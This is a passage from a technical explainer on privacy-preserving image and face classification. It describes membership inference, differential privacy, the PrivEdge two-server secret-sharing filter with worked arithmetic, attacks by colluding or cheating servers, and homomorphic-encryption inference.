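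The method recovers only pictures *on the margin*, the ones the classifier separates least clearly. It also needed simple, fully connected networks and a million passes over the training data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended it to more than two classes, more ordinary training and 5,000 pictures. It left convolutional networks, the usual kind for faces, to future work.

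Large face classifiers give an attacker far fewer equations for each unknown pixel value. The CelebA subset of 1,000 people contains 30,038 pictures. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, that makes about 4.5 billion values, compared with roughly 60 million parameters in a 152-layer network. The equations from those parameters can't determine all the pictures, although they might determine a few. A small customer model trained on a few dozen photos is closer to the conditions in which the attack succeeded.

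### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular picture was in the training data. The attacker already has the picture, so it learns a fact about the person, such as that they were a patient of the clinic that trained the model. The attack relies on networks tending to be more confident on pictures they were trained on.

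The simplest test of whether a picture was in the training set is to guess that it was whenever the classifier labels it correctly. Torp and colleagues' ordinary FaceScrub classifier was right on 100% of its training pictures and 95.8% of new ones, so the test would mistake nearly every new picture for a training picture and be right only about 52% of the time on an equal mix. The network that memorised random labels was right on 99.6% of training pictures and 0.1% of new ones. Anyone who knew the label assigned to a picture could tell almost perfectly whether it had been in that network's training set, although the same network resisted inversion.

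A provider with full access to the model can run finer tests. It can compute the exact error on a picture and how much training on it would still change each parameter, which is usually very little if the network has fitted the picture closely. It can also train similar networks with and without the picture to learn what values to expect in each case.

For face classifiers, revealing that a person is in the training data at all is usually more damaging, and it is easier to find out. A provider with any photo of the person can run it through the customer's model and see whether one class scores very high. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that PrivEdge does not prevent this kind of membership inference, because it reveals the classification result.

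### Differential privacy in training

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any outcome becomes because one record is in the training data, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for that limit failing. The usual method limits how far a single picture can move the parameters at each training step, then adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size.

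The guarantee limits membership inference, even by an attacker who has all the parameters. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the real members. With ε = 5, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the test at that error rate.

Differential privacy's effect on model inversion is less clear. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue that it does little to prevent the attack, because it hides whether a record is present, not what the records have in common. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises their test on MNIST, in which stricter guarantees did not stop the attack. But each MNIST class contains thousands of pictures, so recovering the shape of a 7 doesn't expose anything specific to one picture.

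For faces, the strength of the differential privacy guarantee depends on whether a record is a single picture or everything from one person. If it is a single picture, the guarantee weakens with each further picture of the same person. In the CelebA subset, with about 30 pictures each, ε = 1 per picture becomes ε = 30 per person, which rules out almost nothing. If a record is everything from one person, the guarantee does limit inversion, but accuracy drops severely. Without the brother's pictures, a classifier of 530 people could only guess which label is his and would be right about once in 530 tries. Adding his pictures can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, plus δ. With ε = 1, the classifier would recognise him at most about 0.5% of the time. To reach 90%, ε must be at least 6.2, the same number as the gain in Zhang, Jia and colleagues' measure, because recognising him requires information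 that only his pictures supply.

Each of PrivEdge's networks learns from one person, so a strong differential privacy guarantee for that person would make everyone's network nearly the same and the filter useless. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite the loss of accuracy as a drawback of differential privacy and hide the parameters instead.

Adding noise during training also doesn't protect the query image. The privacy guarantee covers the people whose pictures were used to train the model, and the sister's photo is submitted after training ends.

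## How can two servers detect a private image that neither can see?

In PrivEdge, the provider and the regulator each hold one random-looking piece of the query image and of every registered person's parameters. They exchange messages to run the classifier on these pieces, and they learn only the verdict.

### One network for each registered person

Everyone who registers trains two neural networks on their own pictures. One is the autoencoder that rebuilds pictures. Shamsabadi and colleagues call it the *reconstructor*, R, and for faces and handwriting it has 14 layers. The other, the *discriminator*, D, learns to tell rebuilt pictures from originals. Training adjusts the reconstructor to minimise

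γL_r + βL_a, with γ = 0.999 and β = 0.001

The *reconstruction loss*, L_r, is the average squared difference between the pixels of an original picture x and the rebuilt picture R(x). The *adversarial loss*, L_a, is the average of (D(R(x)) − y)², where y is the label for an original. It shrinks when the discriminator classifies a rebuilt picture as an original. The two networks train in turns, each against the current version of the other. The person no longer needs the discriminator once training ends.

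The brother's reconstructor was trained only on his face, so it rebuilds new photos of him accurately and photos of other people poorly. The filter identifies a photo as showing him when the reconstruction error is small.

Each user trains alone, so the training leaks nothing even if every other user conspires with the provider. A new user can join without anyone else retraining. An earlier design by three of the same researchers required a public feature extractor trained by the provider, which the provider could have used to extract private information. Training one PrivEdge network took ten minutes, but on a data-centre graphics card rather than a phone.

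### Splitting a number into shares

*Additive secret sharing* splits a secret number s into two *shares*. The phone draws a random number r, sends r to the provider and sends s − r to the regulator. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, the *modulus*, so that every possible value of a share is equally likely.

With a modulus of 1,000, only the last three digits count. To share a pixel value of 200, the phone picks 641 at random and sends it to the provider. It sends the regulator 200 − 641 = −441, which becomes 559 after adding 1,000. The two shares add up to 1,200, whose last three digits are 200. The regulator was just as likely to receive 559 for any other pixel value, so it can't learn anything about the pixel from its share alone, however much computing power it has.

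The sister's phone does this for every number in the face crop. Each registered person did the same with the parameters of their reconstructor when they joined.

Adding two secret numbers is easy, because each server adds its own shares. Multiplying a pixel x by a weight w is harder. The product in shares is (x₁ + x₂)(w₁ + w₂), which includes the terms x₁w₂ and x₂w₁, and neither server holds both numbers in either term.

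### Multiplying numbers that neither server knows

The servers solve this with a *multiplication triple*, an idea from the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before any picture arrives, they prepare shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product t = uv. Neither server knows u, v or t.

Suppose the pixel is 200 and the weight is 3. The shares might look like this, again with a modulus of 1,000:

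| Number | Provider's share | Regulator's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel x | 641 | 559 | 200 |
| Weight w | 870 | 133 | 3 |
| Random u | 512 | 678 | 190 |
| Random v | 904 | 91 | 995 |
| Product t = uv | 250 | 800 | 50 |

Each server subtracts its share of u from its share of x, and its share of v from its share of w. It sends both differences to the other server. Both can now add up the differences:

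- e = x − u = 200 − 190 = 10
- f = w − v = 3 − 995 = −992, which wraps round to 8

Each server then computes its share of the answer on its own:

- provider: f·x₁ + e·w₁ + t₁ = 8 × 641 + 10 × 870 + 250 = 14,078, which leaves 78
- regulator: f·x₂ + e·w₂ + t₂ − e·f = 8 × 559 + 10 × 133 + 800 − 80 = 6,522, which leaves 522

The shares add up to 600, which is 200 × 3. This always works because x = e + u and w = f + v, so xw = ef + ev + fu + uv, which is the sum of the two servers' formulas.

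Both servers have seen e = 10, but u was random and neither knows it, so every pixel value remains possible. The servers must never use a triple twice, though. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models on two servers, points out that if two values have the same mask, the difference between the masked values equals the difference between the secrets. If neighbouring pixels shared a mask, those differences would reveal the outline of the face.

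The triples don't depend on the picture, so the servers can prepare them in advance, when demand is low. This preparation is the *offline* phase, and the work after the picture arrives is the *online* phase. PrivEdge used a library called ABY. According to TU Darmstadt's *ABY Developer Guide* (2018), ABY prepares triples with oblivious transfer by default and can use homomorphic encryption instead.

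### How large the numbers can get

Shamsabadi and colleagues write the modulus as 2⁸, or 256, which is large enough to store a pixel but too small to compute with. For example, 200 × 3 = 600 would wrap around twice and come out as 88, and neither server could detect the error.

The secure run must therefore have used a larger modulus, or its answers would have been wrong. TU Darmstadt lists sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits for ABY's shared arithmetic, with 32 as the default. The PrivEdge paper gives ABY's security level but not this setting. The released code may not show which size was used either, because Queen Mary University of London's *Software* page describes it as a Keras implementation, and Shamsabadi and colleagues used Keras for training, not for the two-server computation.

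The final error score would fit in 32 bits, because the largest possible sum of squared differences over 49,152 pixel values is about 3.2 billion and 2³² is about 4.3 billion. The network's weights are a bigger problem because they are fractions. Systems of this type usually store a fraction as a scaled whole number, for example 0.5 as 0.5 × 2¹³ = 4,096. Multiplying two such numbers applies the factor 2¹³ twice, so the servers have to divide by 2¹³ after each layer. The three protocols in the PrivEdge paper don't include this step. Without it, 32-bit numbers would overflow by the third layer.

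### Garbled circuits for the activation

After each layer's multiplications and additions, the network applies a *leaky ReLU* to every result z, which keeps z if it is positive and otherwise multiplies it by a small constant α. To do this, the servers need to know whether z is positive, and neither server can tell that from its share.

PrivEdge uses a *garbled circuit* here, a method due to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The servers write the calculation as a circuit of simple gates that work on single bits. Consider one AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The provider picks two random labels for each wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It calls them A₀ and A₁ for the first input, B₀ and B₁ for the second, and C₀ and C₁ for the output. Then it encrypts the right output label under each pair of input labels:

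| Input bits | Keys needed | Label inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | A₀ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 0 and 1 | A₀ and B₁ | C₀ |
| 1 and 0 | A₁ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 1 and 1 | A₁ and B₁ | C₁ |

The provider shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to the regulator. The regulator holds one label for each input wire, say A₁ and B₀, so it can open only one row, which contains C₀. C₀ is a random string, so the regulator can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1. The regulator uses C₀ as a key for the next gate and works through the whole circuit this way.

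The regulator first needs labels for the bits of both servers' shares. The provider sends the random-looking labels for its own bits. The regulator collects the labels for its own bits by oblivious transfer, so the provider doesn't learn those bits.

The circuit adds the two shares to get z, checks its sign bit and picks either z or αz. It then subtracts a fresh random number that the provider chose and outputs the difference to the regulator. The provider keeps the random number, so the two servers hold new shares for the next layer and neither has seen z.

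PrivEdge switches at every layer between shares, which suit multiplication, and bits and gates, which suit comparison. Shamsabadi and colleagues left out pooling, a common step that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, because it would need more secure comparisons. Their network instead shrinks the picture by moving its filters two pixels at a time.

### From rebuilt pictures to a verdict

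The servers run the shared picture through all N reconstructors and measure how well each one rebuilt it:

dᵢ = sum over all pixel values of (x − x̄ᵢ)²

where x̄ᵢ is the picture as rebuilt by person i's reconstructor. They compute this with shares and triples. Another garbled circuit then finds the smallest dᵢ and compares it with a threshold, which is also secret-shared. If the smallest error is below the threshold, the verdict is person i, and otherwise it is "unknown". Suppose the birthday photo gives errors of 0.03 for the brother, 0.08 for a cousin and 0.12 for the sister, who is also registered. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter names the brother, and the service blocks the picture.

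The formula sums the errors over all pixel values, but the thresholds in the tests range from 0.04 to 0.45. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total error of 0.04 over 49,152 values would mean an almost perfect copy, so the thresholds probably apply to the average error per value.

### How accurate the filter is

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested PrivEdge on faces of film celebrities from the IMDB website, lines of English handwriting from the IAM collection, and handwritten Russian letters. They compared it with ordinary classifiers that have access to all the training pictures in readable form. They measured *recall*, the share of a person's pictures that the filter assigns to that person, and *precision*, the share of the pictures assigned to a person that are really theirs.

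On the faces and letters, PrivEdge did as well as the ordinary classifiers. On the handwriting, it reached 92% recall and 91% precision, about four points below the ordinary classifier. That classifier distinguished only ten writers, far fewer than the 657 in the usual IAM test. The letter test is weak evidence about private images because its 33 classes are letters of the alphabet, not people.

In the face test, recall and precision fell by less than 2.2 percentage points when the number of registered people rose from 10 to 500. But this test left out the threshold, so every picture showed a registered person and the filter only had to identify which one.

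Most pictures that a social network's filter checks show people who haven't registered with it. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested how a filter with ten reconstructors handles pictures of two unregistered celebrities and of zebras. It blocked every celebrity picture at a threshold of 0.3, and every zebra picture only at 0.45. A threshold of 0.3 or higher is therefore useless, because the filter would block almost any portrait. The paper doesn't recommend a lower value. Choosing one probably gets harder as more people register, and this test used only ten reconstructors.

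Each person supplied between 200 and 700 pictures. People with 500 or more had higher recall than people with 200. Their reconstructors were better, but they also rebuilt other people's faces well, so the system mistook pictures of users who had supplied fewer for pictures of them, which lowered precision. PrivEdge needs many more pictures from each person it protects than a face embedding does, since an embedding can find somebody from one stored picture.

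Compressing the test pictures as JPEGs hardly changed the results, even at quality 2 out of 100, although the networks had trained on uncompressed pictures. This suggests the reconstructors rely on coarse features such as the overall colours and shape of the head, since little fine detail survives at quality 2. If so, strangers who look broadly alike may be hard to tell apart.

All the accuracy figures come from networks running in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, outside the secure protocol. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rounding a trained network to whole numbers barely reduces accuracy. That is plausible, but they didn't measure recall or precision in the secure run, and a secure run could go wrong at the missing rescaling step.

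### What one upload costs

The published times are for one reconstructor and one picture:

| Pictures | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (128 × 128, colour) | 16 s | 60 s |
| Handwriting (128 × 128, grey) | 15 s | 57 s |
| Russian letters (32 × 32, colour) | 7 s | 34 s |

Every upload must pass through every registered person's reconstructor. With 500 people and no parallel execution, the online phase takes 500 × 16 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Preparing the triples takes another 30,000 seconds, more than eight hours, so one machine could check about two pictures a day.

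The reconstructors don't depend on one another, so the servers can run them at the same time. With 500 machines, the answer would be ready in about 16 seconds plus the final comparison. This doesn't reduce the total amount of computing, which grows with every person who joins. For a million registered people, one photo would need 16 million machine-seconds online, or about half a year on one machine.

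The real delay would probably be even longer, because the provider and the regulator apparently ran on the same 24-core machine. Two separate organisations would have to exchange messages over the internet at each of the 14 layers.

### If the two servers collude

If the provider and the regulator combine their shares, they can recover each secret with one addition. This gives them every upload whose shares they have kept and every registered person's reconstructor, which they could use to generate faces of that person.

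Shamsabadi and colleagues argue that cloud companies have no incentive to collude, and that regulation or physical barriers can prevent collusion. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for hiring two competing cloud companies to run *Pura*, their two-server system for face recognition. To collude, one company would have to give its rival access to its private data, and the rival would then hold evidence against it.

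That argument is reasonable for a secret deal between two firms, but shares can come together in other ways. A court could order both organisations to hand over their data, or one could buy the other. If both rent their machines from the same cloud company, that company's administrators can access both shares. An intruder can copy one server this year and the other next year, because the shares of a reconstructor stay the same for as long as the person is registered. The servers could limit this by regularly adding a fresh random number to one share and subtracting it from the other, so that shares copied at different times can't be combined. The PrivEdge protocols don't do this.

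Users also cannot check whether the servers keep their promise not to pool their shares. Two servers that secretly pool them send exactly the same protocol messages as two honest ones, so nothing in the service would reveal it. The protection therefore depends on who the regulator is and what it stands to lose.

Collusion between users and one of the servers is much less serious. PrivEdge allows for any number of users pooling what they know with either the provider or the regulator. Together they learn about their own classifiers and the verdicts, but nothing more about other users' classifiers.

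### If a registered person's model rebuilds everything

The filter picks the reconstructor with the smallest error, so a network that copies any picture perfectly would be picked every time. The service would then block every upload and attribute it to whoever submitted that network. The brother's photos would never be matched to his own reconstructor.

Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that secure computation hides the parameters, so neither server can see that a network simply copies its input. As a safeguard, they require the network's middle layers to be smaller than the picture. The provider checks each person's network design, which the servers can do because the shares of a layer have the same dimensions as the layer. They argue that such a network can't learn to copy everything, but leave the proof to future work.

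Even if they are right, a cheat's network only has to rebuild images with less error than everyone else's, not perfectly. The same network trained on a large public collection of faces would probably rebuild a stranger's photo better than 500 networks each trained on one person. The tests showed a mild form of this effect among honest users, as some people's pictures were wrongly matched to users who had more pictures. A lower threshold wouldn't stop the cheat, because the cheat's error is the smallest. The provider could test each new network on public faces, under secret sharing, and reject any that rebuilds all of them well, but PrivEdge doesn't include this check.

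### If a server or an uploader sends false shares

Shares are easy to tamper with. If the provider adds 1 to its share of the product in the example above, the answer becomes 601, and the regulator cannot tell.

A provider could use this to raise the threshold without knowing its value, by adding a large number to its own share. Nearly every upload would then fall below the threshold, and the filter would output the registered person who looks most like the face in the picture. The provider could use a filter meant to block a few photos to guess who is in nearly all of them. The provider also builds the garbled circuits. The regulator receives only encrypted tables and can't tell whether they compute a leaky ReLU or something else.

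The uploader has an even stronger motive to cheat. The sister could secret-share a picture of a zebra, receive the verdict "unknown" and then post the birthday photo. To prevent this, the service has to publish the picture that the servers checked instead of accepting a new upload. It recovers that picture by adding the two shares together after the verdict.

Some protocols, called *actively secure*, detect a cheating server. Ma and colleagues mention one for neural networks, SHARK (2025), but their own system, like PrivEdge, assumes honest-but-curious servers.

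### Split trust at scale for iris scans

World ID, a project that aims to give everybody a digital proof that they are a unique person, already splits trust between parties when handling biometric data. It registers people by scanning their irises and checks that each newcomer hasn't signed up before. *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE* (2026) reports that millions have registered, and describes a design for the project that uses *2-out-of-3 secret sharing*. Three parties each hold a share of every iris code. Any two of them could rebuild the code, but one alone learns nothing about it. The output is a yes or no for each comparison between a new code and a stored one.

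A standard way to make such shares, due to Adi Shamir, uses a straight line. Someone sharing the number 7 picks a random slope, say 3, and gives three parties the heights of the line 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7, but with only one point, every secret is still possible.

Splitting data into shares protects it only if no readable copies are kept. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes*, the Worldcoin Foundation deleted its previous iris code system when it moved to shares.

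World ID has also had to deal with false shares. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) examined the circuit that computes people's shares. It found a missing range check on a "slope", apparently the slope of such a line, which allowed one person to sign up several times. It also found that the part that verifies the shares trusted the other side to supply a correct configuration. Another of the firm's reports, *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report*, covers a version that splits the check between two nodes instead of three parties.

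### Split trust for faces and whole networks

An iris check takes much less computation than PrivEdge because it compares short codes instead of running a neural network. Pura takes the same approach to faces. The phone turns the face into an embedding, encrypts it and sends it to two servers. Each server holds half of the decryption key and half of the encrypted gallery. Together they compute the squared distance between the new embedding and each stored one, find the smallest and compare it with a threshold. Only the user gets the result. For an embedding of 512 numbers, computing the distances takes 512 secure squarings per registered person, while PrivEdge needs 14 layers of multiplications and activations. Xu and colleagues report that Pura is up to 16 times faster than the best earlier system.

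Pura avoids this work by trusting more parties. Xu and colleagues assume that users are honest and that the organisation, which holds the whole gallery in readable form before encrypting it, is fully trustworthy. Assuming honest users suits a company door, where employees want the system to recognise them. But with a photo filter, an uploader who wants to get a picture through could send an embedding of a different face. PrivEdge is better placed to catch this because its servers work on the picture itself, which they can then publish.

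Other systems have made it much faster to run a whole network on hidden pictures. In *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025), the user's device acts as the second server, so nobody has to trust a regulator. In *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning with Packed Secret Sharing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), between 11 and 63 servers share the work, and the picture stays hidden even if several of them collude. The times below come from different machines and networks, so they show only rough magnitudes.

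| System | Who holds the shares | What it ran | Time for one picture | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | Provider and regulator | One person's reconstructor, 128 × 128 face | 76 s | Not reported |
| Balla | User's device and provider | SqueezeNet, a compact network for ordinary photographs | 2.8 s with a graphics card, 3.6 s without | 420 MiB |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 servers, up to 3 colluding | VGG16, a larger network, 32 × 32 picture | 37.5 s on a fast local network | 1.7 GB per server |

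Balla's 2.8 seconds is the most encouraging figure for photographs, but the phone has to exchange 420 MiB itself. The transfer alone would take over a minute per photo on a 50-megabit connection. With two outside servers, the phone sends its shares once and can then go offline.

Adding servers eases the trust problem but increases running time and traffic. Zhang and colleagues pack several numbers into one share to reduce traffic, but the more they pack, the fewer colluding servers the system can withstand. With 63 servers, the system took 84 seconds when designed to withstand 3 colluders and 139 seconds when designed to withstand 20. Each of their pictures has a sixteenth as many numbers as a PrivEdge face crop, so faces would take longer. On a slower network of 100 megabits per second, just sending the data for 11 servers would take over two minutes. They also replaced one step of the protocol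 they built on, which came from a leading security conference, because that step leaked private information.

The activation step has become faster too. In *function secret sharing*, the two servers see only a masked value, x + r, and each holds half of a key for the comparison. Each server evaluates its half alone and gets a share of the answer. This takes far fewer messages than garbled circuits. Ma and colleagues used this method on graphics cards and ran language models 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the previous best system of this kind. However, they treat the model's parameters as public, while PrivEdge has to hide every registered person's network. They also didn't test images.

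None of these systems runs a separate secret neural network for every registered person. A faster protocol would shorten PrivEdge's 76 seconds, but the running time would still grow in proportion to the number of people it protects. A filter for a large social network would more likely run one neural network on each hidden picture and compare the resulting embedding with a secret-shared gallery. The comparison takes only a few hundred multiplications per person. However, someone would have to decide who trains that one network, a question PrivEdge avoided by letting everyone train their own.

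## Can a single provider classify an image that stays encrypted?

PrivEdge protects a photo only as long as the provider and the regulator don't combine their shares. *Homomorphic encryption* removes the need for a second organisation. The phone encrypts the photo with a key that never leaves the phone, the provider computes on the encrypted numbers, and the phone decrypts the answer. The main obstacle is computing time. In early 2022, classifying one small picture with a neural network took about three hours on 64 processor threads. By November 2026, a similar network took less than ten seconds on one accelerator chip.

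### One weighted sum under encryption

A toy scheme shows the principle. It counts modulo 1,000,000, so only the last six digits matter, and the phone's secret key is s = 1,234. To encrypt a pixel value m, the phone picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = a × s + 1,000 × m + e

It sends a and b to the provider. The factor 1,000, called the *scale*, keeps the pixel value clear of the error in the last digits. Suppose the phone encrypts two pixels:

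| Pixel m | Random a | Error e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 507,341 | 4 | 258,798 |
| 50 | 918,260 | −3 | 182,837 |

The provider's weights are 3 and 2. It applies them to the a's and the b's separately:

- 3 × 507,341 + 2 × 918,260 = 3,358,543, which leaves 358,543
- 3 × 258,798 + 2 × 182,837 = 1,142,068, which leaves 142,068

The provider returns 142,068 and 358,543. The phone computes 142,068 − 358,543 × 1,234 modulo 1,000,000, which is 700,006. Dividing by 1,000 and rounding gives 700, the correct value of 3 × 200 + 2 × 50. The provider used its weights unencrypted and never sent them to the phone.

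Anyone could break the toy scheme by trying a million keys, but real schemes use thousands of secret numbers. Without the errors, an attacker who knew some of the pixels could find the key by solving ordinary linear equations. With them, no published method can find it in a feasible time at the recommended sizes. Most systems aim for *128-bit security*, meaning that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

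This scheme meets Lindell's definition of privacy because a simulator without the photo can encrypt a plain black picture instead, and nobody without the key can tell the two ciphertexts apart. The answer also stays encrypted, so the scheme meets the two most important of Joye and Petitcolas's goals, hiding the input and hiding the answer.

The third goal, hiding the model from the user, requires an extra step. The error left in the answer was 6, which is 3 × 4 + 2 × (−3). The phone chose the errors 4 and −3, so it can learn something about the weights from the 6. The provider can hide this information by adding a much larger random error before it replies.

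For the simplest classifiers, this is nearly all the provider has to do. Joye and Petitcolas use encryption schemes that can only add, which is enough because multiplying a number by 3 is the same as adding three copies of it. The phone decrypts the weighted sum and applies the function σ itself, so one request and one reply are enough. The phone learns the sum as well as the probability, but either can be computed from the other.

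### Noise and bootstrapping

A neural network also has to multiply encrypted numbers together, which makes the errors grow quickly. Suppose an encryption scales numbers up by 1,000 and hides the number 5 with an error of 4, so that it contains 5,004. Squaring this and dividing by 1,000 gives about 25,040, which is 25 with an error of 40. Squaring and dividing again gives about 627,002, which rounds to 627 instead of the correct answer, 625.

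Real schemes use a much larger scale and modulus, which allow more multiplications. Each multiplication uses up part of the modulus, called a *level*, and the provider can't multiply any further once the levels run out.

*Bootstrapping* solves this. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026), in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, trace the idea to Craig Gentry, who presented the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. The phone gives the provider an encrypted copy of the secret key. Decryption is a calculation, so the provider can carry it out under encryption, using the encrypted key. This produces a new encryption of the same number with levels left for further calculation, and the provider never sees the number or the key.

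Bootstrapping is slow. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Pacifo* that it took up 72.6% and 82.3% of the running time in two earlier systems for encrypted image classification.

Most current systems use a scheme called *CKKS*, which treats the error like rounding error. In the toy example, CKKS would return 700.006 instead of 700. Neural networks tolerate such small errors, but the errors create a security problem if the user shares the decrypted answer.

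### Many pixels in one ciphertext

A *ciphertext*, the encrypted form of some data, holds a long list of numbers. In a common setting of the CKKS encryption scheme, it has 32,768 places, or *slots*, so a face crop of 49,152 numbers fits into two ciphertexts. One addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once.

The slots can't interact directly, though. To combine neighbouring pixels, the provider has to *rotate* the list, which shifts every number by the same distance. A filter that looks at 3 × 3 pixels needs eight shifted copies of the picture and nine multiplications. Ran, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *FEnc²* that a rotation takes 4.8 milliseconds on a graphics card, while a multiplication by an unencrypted weight takes 0.15. Rotations, including those inside bootstrapping, took about 70% of the time when an earlier system ran networks on large photographs. The paper's method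 arranges pixels in the ciphertexts to reduce the number of rotations, and it ran one of these networks up to 4.55 times faster on a graphics card.

Each rotation distance also needs its own key, which the phone generates from its secret key. In one bootstrapping test in *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these keys took up 10.5 gibibytes even after compression. Uploading them would take half an hour on a 50-megabit-per-second connection. The phone has to upload them only once, but the provider must store a separate set for every user.

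### Why ReLU has to become a polynomial

The activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The provider can't see whether an encrypted number is positive. Since it can only add and multiply, it can compute only polynomials, so it needs one that behaves like ReLU. The quadratic that fits best between −1 and 1, in the sense of least squared error, is

0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x²

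A quadratic approximation of ReLU fitted on the interval from −1 to 1 gives 0.794 at 0.8 and −0.006 at −0.8, close to ReLU's values of 0.8 and 0. At 0, where ReLU has a sharp corner, it gives 0.094 instead of 0. At 10 it gives 52 instead of 10, so the network has to keep the inputs to this approximation inside the interval.

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) used squaring as the activation function and trained the network with it. *CryptoDL* (2017) used low-degree polynomials that resemble the usual activation functions and reached 99.52% accuracy on MNIST. Both work for shallow networks, but the provider has to train a new network instead of using one it already has.

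Ke and colleagues instead approximate ReLU closely with a polynomial of degree 59. Repeated squaring reaches high powers quickly, so evaluating it uses only seven levels. Li and colleagues use a cruder polynomial that needs two levels, then retrain the network to imitate the original's answers, a technique called *knowledge distillation*.

Even a close approximation can fail in a deep network, because small errors push numbers out of the interval where the polynomial is accurate, and the polynomial then magnifies them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Complexity Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, found that this ruined the result with a probability of 25%. The cause was the imaginary part of the complex numbers CKKS uses, which should have been zero. Removing it at each bootstrap solved the problem, and they ran a 110-layer network at almost its original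 accuracy.

### From digits to photographs

CryptoNets was the first practical demonstration of a neural network running on encrypted data. It classified MNIST digits with 99% accuracy, and one run took about 250 seconds. Each run can handle about 4,100 pictures, each in its own slots, which allows the throughput of about 59,000 predictions an hour that Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues reported. A user with a single picture still waits the full 250 seconds. All the pictures in a run must use the same key, so the provider can't fill the spare slots with other people's pictures.

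The usual test for deeper networks is to run ResNet-20, which has 20 layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. The table compares accuracy under encryption with that of the same kind of network without it.

| System | Pictures and network | Time for one picture | Accuracy, encrypted | Accuracy, unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2016) | MNIST, small network | 250 s | 99% | 99% |
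| Lee and colleagues (2022) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 2,271 s on one CPU thread | 91.31% | Almost the same |
| Ke and colleagues (2026) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 810.7 s on one CPU core | 92.21% | 92.41% |
| Ke and colleagues (2026) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 9.87 s on one accelerator | 92.21% | 92.41% |
| NeuJeans | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 56 s | 74.1% | About 76% |

Accuracy is no longer the main problem. Ke and colleagues' encrypted ResNet-20 performs 19 bootstraps per run and loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Speed has also improved. Lee and colleagues' system was 4.67 times faster than its predecessor and used one thread instead of 64. Later software cut the time to about five minutes on a laptop with 15 gigabytes of memory, and the biggest gain after that came from the accelerator. Even so, one chip can classify only about 365 pictures an hour, while an ordinary server classifies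 that many in seconds.

The NeuJeans figures come from *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which also reports 14 seconds for a smaller network, ResNet-18. The accuracy was measured on only 3,000 pictures, so the gap of about two points is approximate. ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, which at the usual 224 × 224 pixels contain about three times as many numbers as a PrivEdge face crop. Running a good face network on an encrypted crop should therefore be possible in about a minute on similar hardware.

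Processing images in batches reduces the average time per image, but not the wait for results. Njungle and colleagues process a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images in about 76 minutes, or 8.86 seconds per image, on a 32-core server using 99 gigabytes of memory. That might suit someone sorting an old photo album, but not someone posting a single picture.

### Letting the phone handle the activations

If the phone helps during the computation, the provider needs neither bootstrapping nor polynomials. Gazelle, a 2018 protocol that many later systems build on, handles a network one layer at a time:

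1. The phone encrypts the layer's inputs and sends them to the provider.
2. The provider computes the weighted sums under encryption, adds a random mask to each and returns them.
3. The phone decrypts the masked sums. It now holds one share of each sum, and the provider's mask gives the provider the other.
4. The two run a garbled circuit on their shares. It applies the exact ReLU and gives each of them a new share for the next layer.

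The noise never builds up beyond one layer, and the provider can use an ordinary trained network. Nguyen and colleagues report that Gazelle is 20 to 30 times as fast as earlier protocols.

However, the phone has to stay online and exchange a lot of data at every layer. Gazelle took about 13 seconds and 1.2 gigabytes of traffic to run a CIFAR-10 network with seven convolutional layers. Its successors, including Balla's SecONNds, replaced the garbled circuits with lighter protocols. Cheetah, from 2022, ran ResNet-50 on an ImageNet photograph in under two and a half minutes with 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. Transferring that much data over a 50-megabit-per-second connection would take about six minutes.

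A dishonest user can also exploit the frequent exchanges by sending malformed values and gradually working out the provider's weights from the replies. A later protocol called MUSE adds checks against this, which make it somewhat slower.

### Encrypting only the later layers

Li and colleagues also reduce the encrypted work, by running the network's early layers on the phone. They retrain only the later layers of a published ResNet-20, so the early layers are the same ones anyone can download. The phone encrypts the features these layers produce, and the provider runs its private layers on them.

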